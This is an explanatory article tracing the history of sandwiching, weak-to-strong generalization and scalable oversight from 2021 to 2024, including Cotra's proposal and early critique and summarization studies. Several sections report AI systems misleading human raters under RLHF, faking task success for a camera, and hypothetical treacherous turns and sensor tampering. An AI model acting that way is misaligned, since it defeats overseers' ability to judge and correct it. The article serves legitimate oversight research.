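# Origins of sandwiching and weak-to-strong generalization as research paradigms, 2021 to 2024

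## What problem were these experiments designed to study?

Sandwiching and weak-to-strong generalization are experimental designs from AI safety research for studying how people can supervise an AI system that is better than they are at a task. The researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, with non-experts supervising the system and experts checking the result. OpenAI published the weak-to-strong design, in which a small language model supervises a larger one, in December 2023. In both designs, the experimenters choose a task whose correct answers they already have, withhold those answers from the supervisor, and use them for scoring.

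It is a roundabout procedure, and the reason for it lies in how developers train language models in the first place.

### Training from human feedback

A newly built language model predicts the next piece of text on a web page, but developers want an assistant that follows instructions. Nobody knows how to write that goal as a formula, so developers rely on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The model produces answers, people rate them, and the developers train the model to produce the kind of answer that people rated highly.

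*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) describes an early version, in which a person compares short segments of an agent's behaviour. OpenAI's post *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains how a simulated robot learned to do a backflip this way. A person watched pairs of video clips and picked the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip. The software worked out a scoring rule that best explained those choices, and the robot practised to raise its score under that rule. The person gave about 900 judgements in under an hour, while the robot got about 70 hours of simulated practice. OpenAI's researchers also spent two hours writing a scoring rule by hand, which produced a less elegant flip.

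Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the procedure to GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model at the time. They hired 40 contractors, who wrote sample answers for the model to imitate and then ranked alternative answers from best to worst. A reward model learned to predict which answer the contractors would prefer, and the researchers then trained GPT-3 to write answers that the reward model scored highly. Raters preferred the result to plain GPT-3 about 85% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues said they had aligned the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and not to any broader notion of human values.

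A reward model learns what raters approve of, which matches what is correct only as long as the raters can tell correct outputs from incorrect ones. This weakness is easy to miss when the ratings are good. OpenAI had already run into it in 2017, when a simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Because the researchers could see what had gone wrong, they were able to fix it by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the raters judge depth.

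The trick can be harder to spot in text. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained two small models, one to answer questions about long passages and one to write programs. People then had 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 to judge each program. Training raised the approval rate by 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the set-up, but barely changed correctness. The judges also got worse at catching mistakes. In one question-answering set-up, they accepted 41.0% of wrong answers before training and 65.1% after it. For programs, the share of incorrect ones they accepted rose by 18.3 points.

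Several limitations make the exact figures less reliable. The models had only about 7 billion parameters each, and the programming model was trained on automatic ratings meant to imitate human ones, based on whether a program passed the two simplest tests. Judges with more time might also have caught more errors. The result is still uncomfortable because nobody had set out to build a misleading model.

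A rater with a whole afternoon might recognize a bad argument about a short story. The OpenAI paper *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives a harder example, a hypothetical model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. No rater could reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

### Scalable oversight

Researchers lacked a form of supervision that stays reliable when the model outperforms its supervisors at the task, which they call scalable oversight. The term originally referred to a concern about the expense of supervision. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) introduced it as one of five practical research problems about AI accidents.

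Amodei and colleagues use the running example of an office-cleaning robot that should throw away stray candy wrappers but put aside stray phones. It could ask people whether they had lost anything, but not very often. The designers want to maximize something like how happy the user would be after inspecting the office for a few hours, but no one can spend that long on every training run. So they rely on signals that are easier to measure, such as visible dirt, and a robot trained to reduce visible dirt can do well by hiding the mess under the rug. Amodei and colleagues therefore looked for ways to train the robot with only a small number of careful checks. In one approach, the robot sees its true score on a small fraction of its attempts and has to learn which of the easier signals predict it.

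By 2022 the emphasis had shifted. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, by Bowman, Hyun and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, defines the problem as supervising "systems that potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". A survey, *AI Alignment* (2023), gives both reasons for the problem, that frequent evaluation is costly and that complex behaviour is hard to evaluate at all. The newer sense is now so settled that *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) attributes it to the 2016 paper.

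The two senses call for different experiments. In the cleaning robot's office, the right verdict is expensive, but the designers can pay for a careful inspection now and then to learn how far the cheap signal has drifted from it. If no inspector is good enough to give the right verdict, they can't make that comparison.

### Strengthening the supervisor

Three papers in 2018 proposed ways to make a limited human judge go further, with AI systems doing part of the judging work.

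*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposes training two AI agents to win debates judged by a person. Each agent answers a question, the two take turns making short statements, and the judge decides which of them gave the most true and useful information. Suppose the question is where to go on vacation, and one agent answers Alaska while the other answers Bali. The first agent objects that the traveller's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may have known nothing about passports at the start, but only has to weigh the last unanswered point.

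The method depends on the claim that in such a debate it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. Irving and colleagues support this with the example of Go, where a novice cannot evaluate a champion's move but can watch two champions finish the game and count the score. They also draw an analogy with complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are for computers. A judge limited to quick computations can solve problems in the class NP, whose solutions are quick to verify, by checking a proposed answer directly. By judging a debate between perfect players, the same judge can solve problems in PSPACE, a class that includes perfect play in many board games and that most theorists believe is far larger. Human judges are not algorithms and real agents do not play perfectly, and Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim holds in a given setting is an empirical matter. In their own experiment,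 the judge was an image classifier rather than a human, and it saw only the pixels of a handwritten digit that two agents revealed. With six pixels revealed, its accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9%.

The other two proposals break a task into parts that people can handle. Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) introduced the first, iterated amplification, in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A person with a question too hard to answer alone splits it into subquestions, passes these to copies of the current model, and combines the replies. The model then learns to give the combined answer directly. In the next round, this slightly better model handles the subquestions, so the person and the copies together can still answer harder questions than any single copy can.

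Christiano and colleagues tried it on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The model learned to solve them almost as fast as it did when trained on the correct answers. A hand-written algorithm split up the problems, though, and the researchers note that the experiments did not test whether people can split up interesting real tasks.

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes recursive reward modelling, which applies a similar idea to the rating step. Training a model to write fantasy novels would require someone to read every draft. Developers could first train assistants on easier jobs, such as summarizing the plot, checking the grammar or describing how a character develops, and a person could then rate the novel with the assistants' help. This relies on work being easier to evaluate than to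 produce, which seems right for novels but less obviously right for yes-or-no questions, as Leike and colleagues observe. They also leave open whether small mistakes by the early assistants grow into larger ones further along the chain.

Neither family of ideas has become routine. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, 2025) argues that debate could keep an AI research agent from sabotaging its employer's work, but the argument depends on solving open research problems. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using such protocols in production. Companies do not document everything they do, so the lack of documented cases does not show that nobody uses them.

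### Why oversight methods are hard to test

Suppose a team holds a debate about the million lines of code, and the judge concludes that the code is safe. To check whether debate worked, the team would need someone who could tell whether the code is safe, and that person would have made a better judge in the first place. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) argues more generally that oversight methods are hard to verify because people, by definition, struggle to evaluate the tasks that require them. Failure may also go unnoticed, because a judge fooled by a clever agent can be as satisfied as one who has learned the truth. Similarly, raters in the study by Wen and colleagues grew more approving of answers that were no better.

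When researchers use tasks that people can check, the answers are available, but oversight techniques are hardly needed. Bowman and colleagues remark that with current systems such techniques are often both unnecessary and cumbersome. According to Burns and colleagues, most earlier alignment research either addressed the problem of supervising superhuman models but was limited to theory and toy examples, or studied people supervising existing models and did not address that problem.

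The usual workaround is to keep a task with checkable answers and weaken the supervisor. In one task from the Bowman paper, a time limit is enough to do this. Participants answer multiple-choice questions about short stories of around 5,000 words, which normally take 15 to 30 minutes to read, but they get only 5 minutes. They cannot finish the story, so they have to question an AI assistant that has the text but makes frequent mistakes, and decide what to believe. The questions already have correct answers, which the participants never see and the researchers use afterwards to score them.

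Those answers are the ground truth, which the experimenters withhold from the supervisor and use for scoring. Ground truth can be the correct answers or expert judgements that the experimenters accept as correct. Here, it is the judgement of several readers who had no time limit. The experiment therefore compares people in a bad position to judge with people in a good one, and treats the latter's answers as correct.

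The experiments have to strictly withhold the correct answers, because the situation they imitate has no answer key. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that no ground truth will exist for tasks beyond human evaluation, and that they allow themselves access to it in their experiments for scientific purposes. Bowman and colleagues want techniques that people could apply correctly on the first attempt, without feedback from anyone who knows better. It is unclear how closely a reader in a hurry resembles someone for whom the task is too difficult, since more time would solve the first person's problem but might not solve the second's.

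### Capability and alignment

A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks the skill, or because it has the skill and doesn't apply it when asked. Bowman and colleagues call a model *capable* of a task if a small or moderate intervention, such as some further training on good examples or a few worked examples in the prompt, gets it to perform well. They call it *misaligned* on that task if it is capable in this sense but still does badly when a user simply asks. A model can be misaligned in this way without having bad intentions. For example, it might have been trained on both sound medical research and decades of debunked advice, and repeat whichever the wording of the question brings up.

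Elicitation means getting a model to apply knowledge or skill it already has, as opposed to teaching it something new. This distinction is the main reason to hope that weak supervisors can supervise stronger models. Burns and colleagues argue that a model able to write complicated code should also have a good internal representation of whether the code follows the user's instructions. If so, the supervisor only has to elicit that knowledge and does not need to know more than the model does.

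The line between the two is blurry in practice, because "moderate" training on good examples can teach a model new things as well as draw out what it already knows, and Bowman and colleagues set no threshold for what counts as moderate. Establishing that a model is capable also takes high-quality task data, so somebody must have correct answers at this stage too. Still, the distinction helps experimenters choose a model and task. If the model has never learned the relevant medical knowledge, no supervisor can elicit it, and a poor score would not be evidence against the supervision method.

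## What did Cotra propose in 2021, and what did she say it could not show?

Ajeya Cotra, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* in March 2021. In the blog post, she argues that researchers should practise closing the gap between what existing models can do and what they do when asked. This was her own view, as Open Philanthropy had not decided whether to prioritize such work. She says in a footnote that people working on long-term alignment at OpenAI and DeepMind had thought along similar lines, and that discussions with Paul Christiano and Holden Karnofsky had informed her thinking.

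### Health advice from GPT-3

Her main example is a person who is ill and wants to know what to do. GPT-3 was trained on a vast amount of text about symptoms and remedies, and its responses to some prompts suggested that it could use this information. Cotra suspected that it could give better advice than strangers on Reddit or Facebook. But GPT-3 continues text the way it would be likely to continue on the internet, where the reply to a health question usually comes from a random user. She calls this a "strange improv game". People with less medical knowledge than GPT-3 would have to get it to give its best advice, and they would need some way to tell whether they had succeeded.

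Cotra calls a model narrowly superhuman if it is, or could be, better than some large group of people at a particular task. The group can be ordinary, such as the workers on Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. In 2021, models beat all humans only in well-defined domains such as games.

The words "could be" matter because, as the researcher Abram Demski pointed out in the comments, GPT-3 might have no hidden competence to bring out. It might contain both good medical advice and nonsense, with nothing inside it to distinguish them. Training could then work only if somebody supplied an outside filter for truth. Demski guessed that GPT-3 lay somewhere between this case and one in which it had the medical knowledge but imitated people who lacked it. He also found the name odd, because one could argue just as well that GPT-3 had more knowledge of chemistry or politics than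 the average person. Cotra agreed that the name was awkward and said she was looking for a better one. She explained that she wanted tasks where poor performance seems to come mostly from misalignment rather than missing capability.

### Which projects count

Cotra considers AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go-playing program, a poor case study, even though it is better than any human at Go and probably makes moves that top players could not reliably recognize as good. A computer can determine who won a game of Go, and with enough training this signal alone brings out the program's full ability, so nobody has to judge the moves. Go therefore has no real outer alignment problem, because the training signal already captures what people want. It could still have an inner alignment problem if the trained program pursued something other than what the signal rewarded.

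Cotra wanted fuzzy tasks, such as giving advice, summarizing, answering questions and writing stories. These tasks have no simple automatic measure of success, so developers have to rely on human demonstrations and ratings.

Cotra proposed projects in which researchers first choose a fuzzy task on which a leading model seems able to do much better than some reference group, such as Mechanical Turk workers. The researchers then look for a training procedure that lets this group train the model to do the task better than the group's members could, and ideally better than they could even verify without help. She calls this part reward learning. The procedure must not rely on the researchers' own knowledge of the subject in a way that would not carry over to other subjects.

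For the next part, scalability, the researchers should show, by argument or experiment, that the human work would not grow much if the model were 10 or 100 times bigger, or if each instance of the task took 10 or 100 times as long to evaluate. The last part, interpretability and robustness, is to study how the trained model behaves and fix any problems, such as lying. Cotra did not expect this formula to be the best one, and offered it mainly to give people something concrete to react to.

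The more obvious a project's training signal, the less Cotra counted it as part of the programme. She excluded making models larger, because the aim was to realize the potential of existing ones. Training GPT-4 would therefore not have counted, and its training signal, predicting the next piece of text, is also very precise. She recommended fine-tuning, or further training, an existing model with far more than a billion parameters.

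Work that needs no human feedback probably doesn't count either. Self-driving cars mostly don't qualify for this reason, since their neural networks largely learned to recognize objects from labelled datasets. For the driving itself, simple measures such as distance to other cars and smoothness of acceleration would probably be enough. Finally, the result should be useful to somebody, which Cotra treated as a sign that the researchers had picked a hard enough problem.

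### What the summarization work had achieved

Cotra knew of no paper that carried out the whole formula. The closest was *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon et al., 2020), by a team that Christiano had led. The team trained a large language model to summarize Reddit posts. Human examples were plentiful because people who write long posts often add a short summary marked "TL;DR". After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the model's summaries were better than the posters' own.

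So the model outdid the people who had supplied the examples, but not really the people who rated it, since they could still evaluate its summaries. Cotra allows one exception that she thinks is meaningful. Stiennon and colleagues got more out of human judgement than a naive set-up would have, because they trained their raters, controlled the quality of their work, combined ratings carefully and found easier ways to frame the question.

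The paper only partly followed the rest of the formula. The researchers made no explicit argument about scalability, although their method does not depend on the subject and could plausibly work for much harder tasks. They did find one pathology, which was that the summaries became repetitive or offensive when they optimized too hard against the reward model. They dealt with this by penalizing the model for straying too far from the way people write summaries. Cotra wanted the next projects to reach the point where raters can no longer judge the output reliably.

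### How sandwiching works

A team that goes beyond what its raters can judge cannot tell whether it has succeeded. Cotra proposed placing the model between two groups of people, one less capable than the model at the task and one more capable, and finding ways to help the less capable group reproduce the other group's judgements. For health advice, the less capable group could be users of a forum and the more capable group could be doctors.

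In her coding example, expert software engineers first demonstrate how to write short functions that solve simple puzzles, and give feedback on the model's attempts. The researchers fine-tune the model on this material to learn how well it can do under good supervision. They then try to match that performance using a process that people who can't code, or can't solve the puzzles, can carry out. If the second version of the model does worse, the supervision method still falls short.

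The same steps apply to long answers about economics or physics, where experts in the subject supervise first and people who know very little about it then have to match them. The third example is translation between English and French. People fluent in both languages supervise first, then people who speak one fluently and barely know the other, or have only a dictionary to help them. Cotra mentions that Lample and colleagues did something similar in 2018, though without human feedback.

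How could someone with a dictionary supervise a translator? Cotra had four guesses about what would help, and expected the answer to combine them:

- The researchers could train other models to assist, for example by explaining technical terms or by finding and summarizing relevant papers.
- They could break the problem into pieces and divide these among many people, as in Christiano's work on amplification.
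- They could get the model to explain its behaviour in simpler terms that connect to things its supervisors understand, which might take the form of a debate.
- They could find better ways to train the human workers and to separate their good judgements from noise and mistakes.

Most of this was familiar from the 2018 proposals, but they had lacked a test on real tasks with human supervisors. Sandwiching offered a common test, since any of the four approaches can be used to try to close the gap between non-experts and experts, and comparison with the experts' version shows how much of the gap remains. Cotra warned that models might still be too weak to give human evaluators meaningful help. In that case, she thought it worthwhile to continue projects like the summarization work and watch for chances to go further. Daniel Ziegler proposed criteria for choosing sandwiching projects in August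 2021, and Bowman and colleagues relaxed the original procedure for their 2022 experiment.

### Why practise on weak models

Cotra argued for this by analogy with engineering, where people make progress by building prototypes and improving them. Researchers can prepare to supervise far more capable models by practising with models that outperform particular people in some ways. This practice would also make serious problems more likely to appear while models are too weak to cause a catastrophe and researchers still have time to study them.

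Cotra expected the work to teach researchers the mundane details on which much of the success of human feedback may depend, such as who the judges are, how much practice they get and how the question is worded. She thought that models made properly helpful could assist with forecasting, policy and alignment research as AI becomes more powerful. Researchers could also test long-term proposals such as amplification, or happen upon a solution that theorists had not thought of. Cotra estimated that between a third and three-quarters of the work's value came from finding or verifying long-term solutions.

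### Models that behave well only in training

The first objection Cotra lists to her proposal concerns what alignment researchers call a treacherous turn. A sufficiently capable model might notice that it is in training, behave helpfully in order to survive it, and cause great harm once it can tell that training is over. Giving better medical advice than Mechanical Turk workers seems largely unrelated to this danger.

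Cotra largely grants the point. She was very uncertain how relevant the work would turn out to be, and called it a weakness of her projects that she had not designed them to find and correct such behaviour. Sandwiching has no particular way to catch it, because the method compares two versions of a model on a task, and a model behaving well for appearances would do well in that comparison. Experts help with mistakes they can see in the output, but here nothing would be wrong with the output until later.

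Cotra gave three reasons to do the research despite this limit. She said that little other research addressed treachery directly, except some of the conceptual work, whose prospects were unclear. She thought that smaller and less competent forms of treachery would probably come first, so researchers with experience of large models might learn to look for them. She also thought that a significant part of the risk came from more mundane failures, such as bad training signals, which the work was better suited to address.

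### When no expert is better than the model

Sandwiching also needs people who are better than the model at the task. The method was available in 2021 because GPT-3 could give better advice than some people but not all. In an appendix, Cotra asks what happens when a model becomes better than every human at some fuzzy task, such as picking stocks, and there is no expert-trained version to compare it with. She says she is very unsure of the answer.

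Cotra starts by assuming that if a technique works when a model is more capable than its supervisors but less capable than experts, it has a good chance of still working when the model surpasses the experts. Suppose one set of tools, built without expert knowledge, lets novices, amateurs and competent practitioners supervise a model equally well in several fields. The supervisors' own expertise then no longer matters over the range tested. She sees no particular reason why the tools should fail when the model goes from slightly less capable than the best humans to slightly more capable.

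This is a sensible argument for a small step. But its evidence comes mainly from varying the people, while its prediction is about a change in the model. A model that has overtaken the best experts at a task may also have become better at other things, including winning over its raters. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on AI alignment, raised this problem when he commented on a draft. He asked whether the experiment had kept the AI below the level at which it could model human psychology in detail, used only a small amount of optimization, and kept the environment the same between training and testing. A much smarter system might break all of these conditions at once. Yudkowsky wanted anyone who reported a success to list the conditions it might depend on, though he did not call such experiments useless.

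He also thought that the experts could provide a check on a method as long as the researchers did not try too many times. A team that tests dozens of methods against the same experts and keeps whichever one passes may have found a method that suits only those experts and that task. If the model surpassed all experts, the team would have no second chance to find this out.

Cotra suggests three ways to check a technique when the model is already better than everyone:

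- Researchers could strengthen both layers. Top hedge-fund analysts would supervise one version of a stock-picking model and ordinary people another, and both groups would have the best available assistance. If the assistance works, the two models should behave alike.
- They could use hindsight, and compare a model trained on the assisted analysts' feedback with one trained on what share prices actually did over the following year.
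- They could build tools for looking inside a model and check whether its reasons make sense. Professional Go players might try such tools on AlphaGo Zero first, to see whether they learn anything new about the game.

The first check could mislead, since two groups that rely on the same assistants may agree because the assistants have fooled both. Hindsight avoids this problem because the share prices do not depend on anyone's judgement. However, it only works where results arrive fairly soon and are easy to read. Cotra liked using hindsight to check a technique but found it scary as the sole basis for training. Much more capable systems could eventually tamper with the cameras and sensors that people use to measure outcomes, which would make the measurements no more trustworthy than the raters. She called the third idea more speculative than the other two.

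### Feedback that rewards what looks good

The alignment researcher John Wentworth started the longest exchange under the post. He liked sandwiching but distrusted much of what surrounded it. He called any project that judged its success entirely by human feedback "completely and totally doomed", because training on that feedback rewards whatever looks good to the raters. He also expected such projects to produce the most impressive demonstrations, because their output would look as good to investors and other engineers as it did to the raters.

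Wentworth thought that sandwiching dealt with this problem explicitly, provided people understood that it is interesting only if the experts and their data are kept entirely out of the training process. Otherwise the non-experts would be passing on expert knowledge already built into their tools, and the result would not be evidence about situations in which no experts exist. Cotra agreed with this condition and said she should have emphasized it more. It applies to the version of the model that the non-experts supervise, since the experts do supply data for the benchmark version.

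The two disagreed about how hard the problem was. Wentworth gave 80% odds that nobody could find a solution that carried over between domains without major conceptual progress. He based this on experience outside AI. For example, a business owner who needs a contract knows roughly what she wants but doesn't know the law, and her lawyer has the opposite problem. They would have solved a sandwich problem if they could reliably produce a contract as good as one by a business owner who was also an expert in law. Wentworth thought people had faced this situation for centuries and still had no good solution. He had seen the same thing with product designers who could or could not write code, and with customers buying mortgages.

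Cotra replied that people had put little effort into the problem so far and that nobody knew whether it was fairly easy or very hard. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, added that the business owner could do as well as the expert if she spent a year studying the relevant law. He said this is impractical in ordinary life, but methods such as iterated amplification might get a similar benefit from many copies of a model that each think briefly. Wentworth objected that a large bureaucracy of short-term thinkers is not equivalent to one person thinking for a long time. Shah conceded that he had been speaking loosely, and said that an argument for safety requires that a large team of non-expert copies can together be as capable as an expert.

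The contract analogy is good evidence that goodwill and conversation are not enough, but it is weaker evidence about AI, because a client can't retrain her lawyer on thousands of comparisons or have one copy of him criticize another. Nobody had yet tried these techniques on a sandwich problem, so the 80% was a considered guess.

One commenter raised a separate difficulty with the upper layer. On a moral question such as abortion, most non-experts may hold one view and most of the supposed experts the other, without either group being mistaken. Reproducing the experts' judgements would then not indicate good supervision. Wentworth thought such disagreements mattered little for whether AI ends in disaster, but they do narrow the range of suitable tasks. Medical advice is suitable because people broadly agree on what makes it good.

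### Looking inside the model

Yudkowsky and his MIRI colleague Evan Hubinger commented on the draft in the first days of March 2021, and the comments appeared publicly soon afterwards. Yudkowsky was friendlier than Cotra had expected. His main reservation was that her formula focused on improving the model's answers from outside, without examining how the model works inside. GPT-3 clearly contained a lot of medical knowledge, and he would have preferred research on finding that knowledge and getting the model to apply it. Training from outside was only one approach, and he thought it was perhaps not the most promising. He advised Cotra to state the problem clearly and leave the solution open, since 19 out of 20 ideas in machine learning don't work especially well.

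He also distinguished sandwiching from the health-advice example, which aims to elicit information GPT-3 already has. Sandwiching seemed more ambitious to him because the model has to end up better than the feedback it receives. He thought the important question was how to run a system that searches for good answers without it finding answers that merely fool people. Researchers could study this by protecting easily fooled people from such answers while people who are harder to fool check the result.

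Cotra thought there was room for both kinds of work. She had emphasized making people harder to fool because the problem was concrete and progress was very easy to recognize. She also changed the draft in several places to make clear that her formula was only one version of the idea.

Hubinger worried that a team trying to make GPT-3 give good medical advice would waste much of its time on details specific to medicine. He wanted models whose answers give people everything the models have learned, a property Christiano had named ascription universality, and he doubted that building useful products was the best way to achieve it. He would rather have told people to get truthful answers out of GPT-3 without focusing on a particular application.

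Cotra answered that a goal of honesty would draw researchers to errors that people can already notice, whereas the interesting part is getting a model to add something to what people can do. She gave the example of training GPT-3 to write a good mystery story with feedback from people who are not good writers, or perhaps don't even speak the language. Hubinger said this made him more convinced, though he still feared a lot of useless product engineering. Their exchange led her to add a section to the post on why she did not just propose testing Christiano's ideas. She wrote that few people understood those ideas well enough to design a test, and that the ideas might look quite different within a year or two.

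### Is this ordinary product work?

Cotra expected readers to be suspicious of her proposal because someone who only wanted to make money would also want AI models to be useful. She gave several differences between her programme and commercial work. A company can often improve its results most cheaply by making the model bigger, which her programme rules out. Companies also look for easy problems and accept shortcuts that work for only one application. Sandwiching makes little commercial sense because it means turning away the best available supervisors and struggling to get the same result from worse ones.

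A related worry was that impressive results would attract more investment in AI and speed up its development. Cotra estimated that the world was spending tens of billions of dollars a year on AI, about a hundred times as much as on the kind of alignment work she proposed. Each dollar of that work would therefore have to attract about $100 of other investment to speed up AI in proportion, which she thought unlikely in a boom already under way. She admitted that exciting demonstrations attract money more easily than written arguments do, and that this made her somewhat less enthusiastic. The person who selected the post for promotion on the forum LessWrong was not persuaded, replying that people worried about AI risk had already had far more influence than their numbers would suggest.

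Cotra later became more pessimistic about AI in public, arguing in a post that naive safety efforts would probably end in an AI takeover. When a reader asked in 2022 whether she had changed her mind about her 2021 proposal, she replied that she was "still fairly optimistic about sandwiching". She said the post had deliberately considered naive strategies, but that carefully constructed versions of debate, amplification and recursive reward modelling might make a significant difference, and that sandwiching was a way to test them.

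Other people were slower to take up the proposal. A reader who reviewed Cotra's post about 20 months after it appeared found that little sandwiching research had followed. Many people were by then using human feedback to fine-tune language models, but few wanted to handicap their own set-up to understand it better. The main follow-up the reviewer knew of was from Samuel Bowman's group, which was working on artificial sandwiching.

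## Did help from models improve human judgement in the first studies?

Cotra explained sandwiching mostly through examples. In August 2021 Daniel Ziegler, who had worked on the summarization research she praised, listed criteria for a good sandwiching project. They are useful for comparing the 2021 and 2022 studies that tested parts of the idea before anyone ran a full sandwiching experiment.

### What a sandwiching project needs

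Ziegler's first requirement is an aligned metric, a way to score the model that reflects what people want from it. The scores can come from experts or another source of ground truth. The project also needs a model that is narrowly superhuman compared with the labellers who supply its training data. Researchers could check this by training the model directly on the aligned metric, though Ziegler noted that this might be expensive.

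Labellers may do worse than the model because they lack knowledge of the subject, as in Cotra's examples, or because researchers limit how long the labellers can think or how much they can read. Ziegler expected such limits to weaken the comparison with future superhuman models. He was more interested in gaps in knowledge, but thought it might be hard to find models strong enough to know more than the labellers.

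Ziegler's third criterion is headroom. Ordinary methods, such as training on the labellers' own ratings, should leave the model well short of what it could achieve, mainly because the training signal is poor. In the weaker version of this criterion, a better signal would help a model of the same size, though a larger model would also do better. Ziegler said the summarization project had met this version. He preferred tasks on which larger models do no better, or level off far below the best possible performance, because he expected future systems to be in that position.

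Finally, the researchers need a simple approach that they expect to work. Ziegler was willing to accept methods that suit only one task or that stop working on harder ones, although he had been stricter in the past. He advised against complicated schemes for breaking up a task until it was clear that nothing simpler would work.

Ziegler tried the criteria on a proposal in which a model answers questions about a document almost as long as the model can process at once. Each labeller sees only snippets of about 200 tokens, or roughly 150 English words. He gave the proposal 5 out of 5 for its aligned metric, because people who read the whole document can check the answers.

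It got only 3 for its model, which would be superhuman only compared with people who couldn't see most of the document. Good questions would also be hard to find, because supervision is too easy if a single snippet contains the answer, and if the answer depends on several distant passages, the models of 2021 might not find it either.

Headroom got the lowest score, 2. Ziegler worried that better supervision would hardly improve on the obvious baseline, either a model with no extra training or one trained on documents short enough for the labellers to read in full. Making the model larger would probably be one of the best ways to improve its performance, so the project could meet only the weaker version of the criterion.

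The plan of attack, which William Saunders had suggested, scored 4. One model would learn to check whether a snippet supports an answer, a second would search the document for the snippet most likely to pass this check, and a third would choose the answer with the best support. The plan could fail if a snippet is misleading out of context, or if a reader has to connect several passages to see why the snippet matters. Ziegler hoped that other projects would score somewhat better overall.

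His criteria favour tasks with checkable answers, which make experiments easier to score but are less like the fuzzy tasks Cotra wanted.

### Summaries of whole books

A month later, Ziegler co-wrote *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021), which used the kind of recursive scheme he had told others not to start with. The study trained GPT-3 to summarize novels. A labeller took more than 12 hours on average to read a book and another hour to summarize it, so collecting thousands of ratings of complete summaries was impractical.

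A simple program cut each book into about 200 sections. The model summarized each section, then summarized those summaries in batches of 10 to 13, and repeated this until one summary covered the book. At each stage, labellers wrote sample summaries for the model to imitate and chose the better of two summaries it had produced. They did not have to read the book, because they could read the model's earlier summaries instead.

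To test the result, the researchers took the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, none of which were in the model's training data. Two labellers read each book, wrote their own summaries, and rated the model's summaries and each other's from 1 to 7. The best model got a 6 for just over 5% of its summaries and a 5 for more than 15%. Some human summaries got the same scores, but the human average was considerably higher than the model's. The model often left out important details or wrote something closer to a list of events than a story.

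Some mistakes came from the scheme itself. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, someone asks for the main character's hand. The rest of the chapter makes clear that the request is for a dance, but the model was given only that passage and reported a marriage proposal.

Labellers at the next stage had little chance of catching such a mistake, because they judged each summary against the text the model had received, which after the first stage was the model's own summaries. An accurate summary of a wrong summary could therefore get a good rating. Readers of the whole book rated the finished summaries lower than labellers had rated any of the separate steps, which Wu and colleagues attribute to accumulated errors. They would have liked labellers to consult the book when necessary and use the summaries only as an aid, but their models could not process enough text and doing so would have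 made the labellers' job harder.

The study has a good aligned metric, since the final judges had read the book. It is weaker on the second criterion, because the model wrote worse summaries than the labellers did and saw no more of the book at each step than they could. There was plenty of room for improvement, but poor supervision was only one possible reason for the shortfall. For example, the largest model got worse after further training on all stages of the task, and the researchers could not explain why or rule out a bug.

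The researchers concluded that breaking up a task and collecting human feedback on the parts can be a practical way to supervise work on long documents, but they left open which other tasks people could break up this way. The study shows that the model's summaries made supervision much cheaper, but not that they improved anyone's judgement, because no group of labellers rated the same work without the summaries.

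### Critiques written by a model

Saunders, Yeh and colleagues at OpenAI (2022) made that comparison in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, using summaries of one aspect of a text, such as its setting. In one example, the summary places a story in a medieval kingdom, and the critique is that it should have mentioned that the kingdom is in the video game Minecraft.

The researchers trained a model on critiques that labellers had written. They then asked labellers to list as many flaws in a summary as they could find, with no time limit. Half of the labellers on each question worked alone, while the other half saw up to eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore. The summaries came from the same model, from people doing their best, or from people who had planted a flaw that was hard to notice.

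Labellers with assistance found about 50% more flaws and took little or no extra time. When they reviewed the model's own summaries, the share in which they found any flaw rose from 54% to 78%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

Finding more flaws does not prove better judgement, because the labellers might have accepted bad critiques. They edited only 15.3% of the critiques they used. The misleading summaries helped to check this, because the people who wrote them had recorded the flaws they planted. Labellers found these flaws 27% of the time on their own and 45% of the time with assistance, with an error of about 5 points on each figure. The writers also considered about the same share of critiques valid in both groups, 73% for unassisted labellers and 71% for assisted ones. The largest increase was in minor flaws, but labellers also found more of the serious ones.

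An earlier experiment by the same team tested whether critiques helped people choose the better of two summaries, the kind of judgement that RLHF relies on. The researchers treated the combined verdict of five unassisted people as correct. Human-written critiques produced a statistically significant improvement, but the improvement from the model's critiques was too small to distinguish from noise. The researchers dropped the experiment because detecting an effect needed too much labelling. So there is good evidence that the model helped people notice flaws, but much weaker evidence that this helped them pick the better summary.

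By Ziegler's standards, critiques are an excellent plan of attack because they are simple and easy to try on other tasks. The experiment only partly provides an aligned metric. The planted flaws give a fairly independent standard, but for the other summaries the researchers had to rely on labellers, who the experiment showed miss many flaws.

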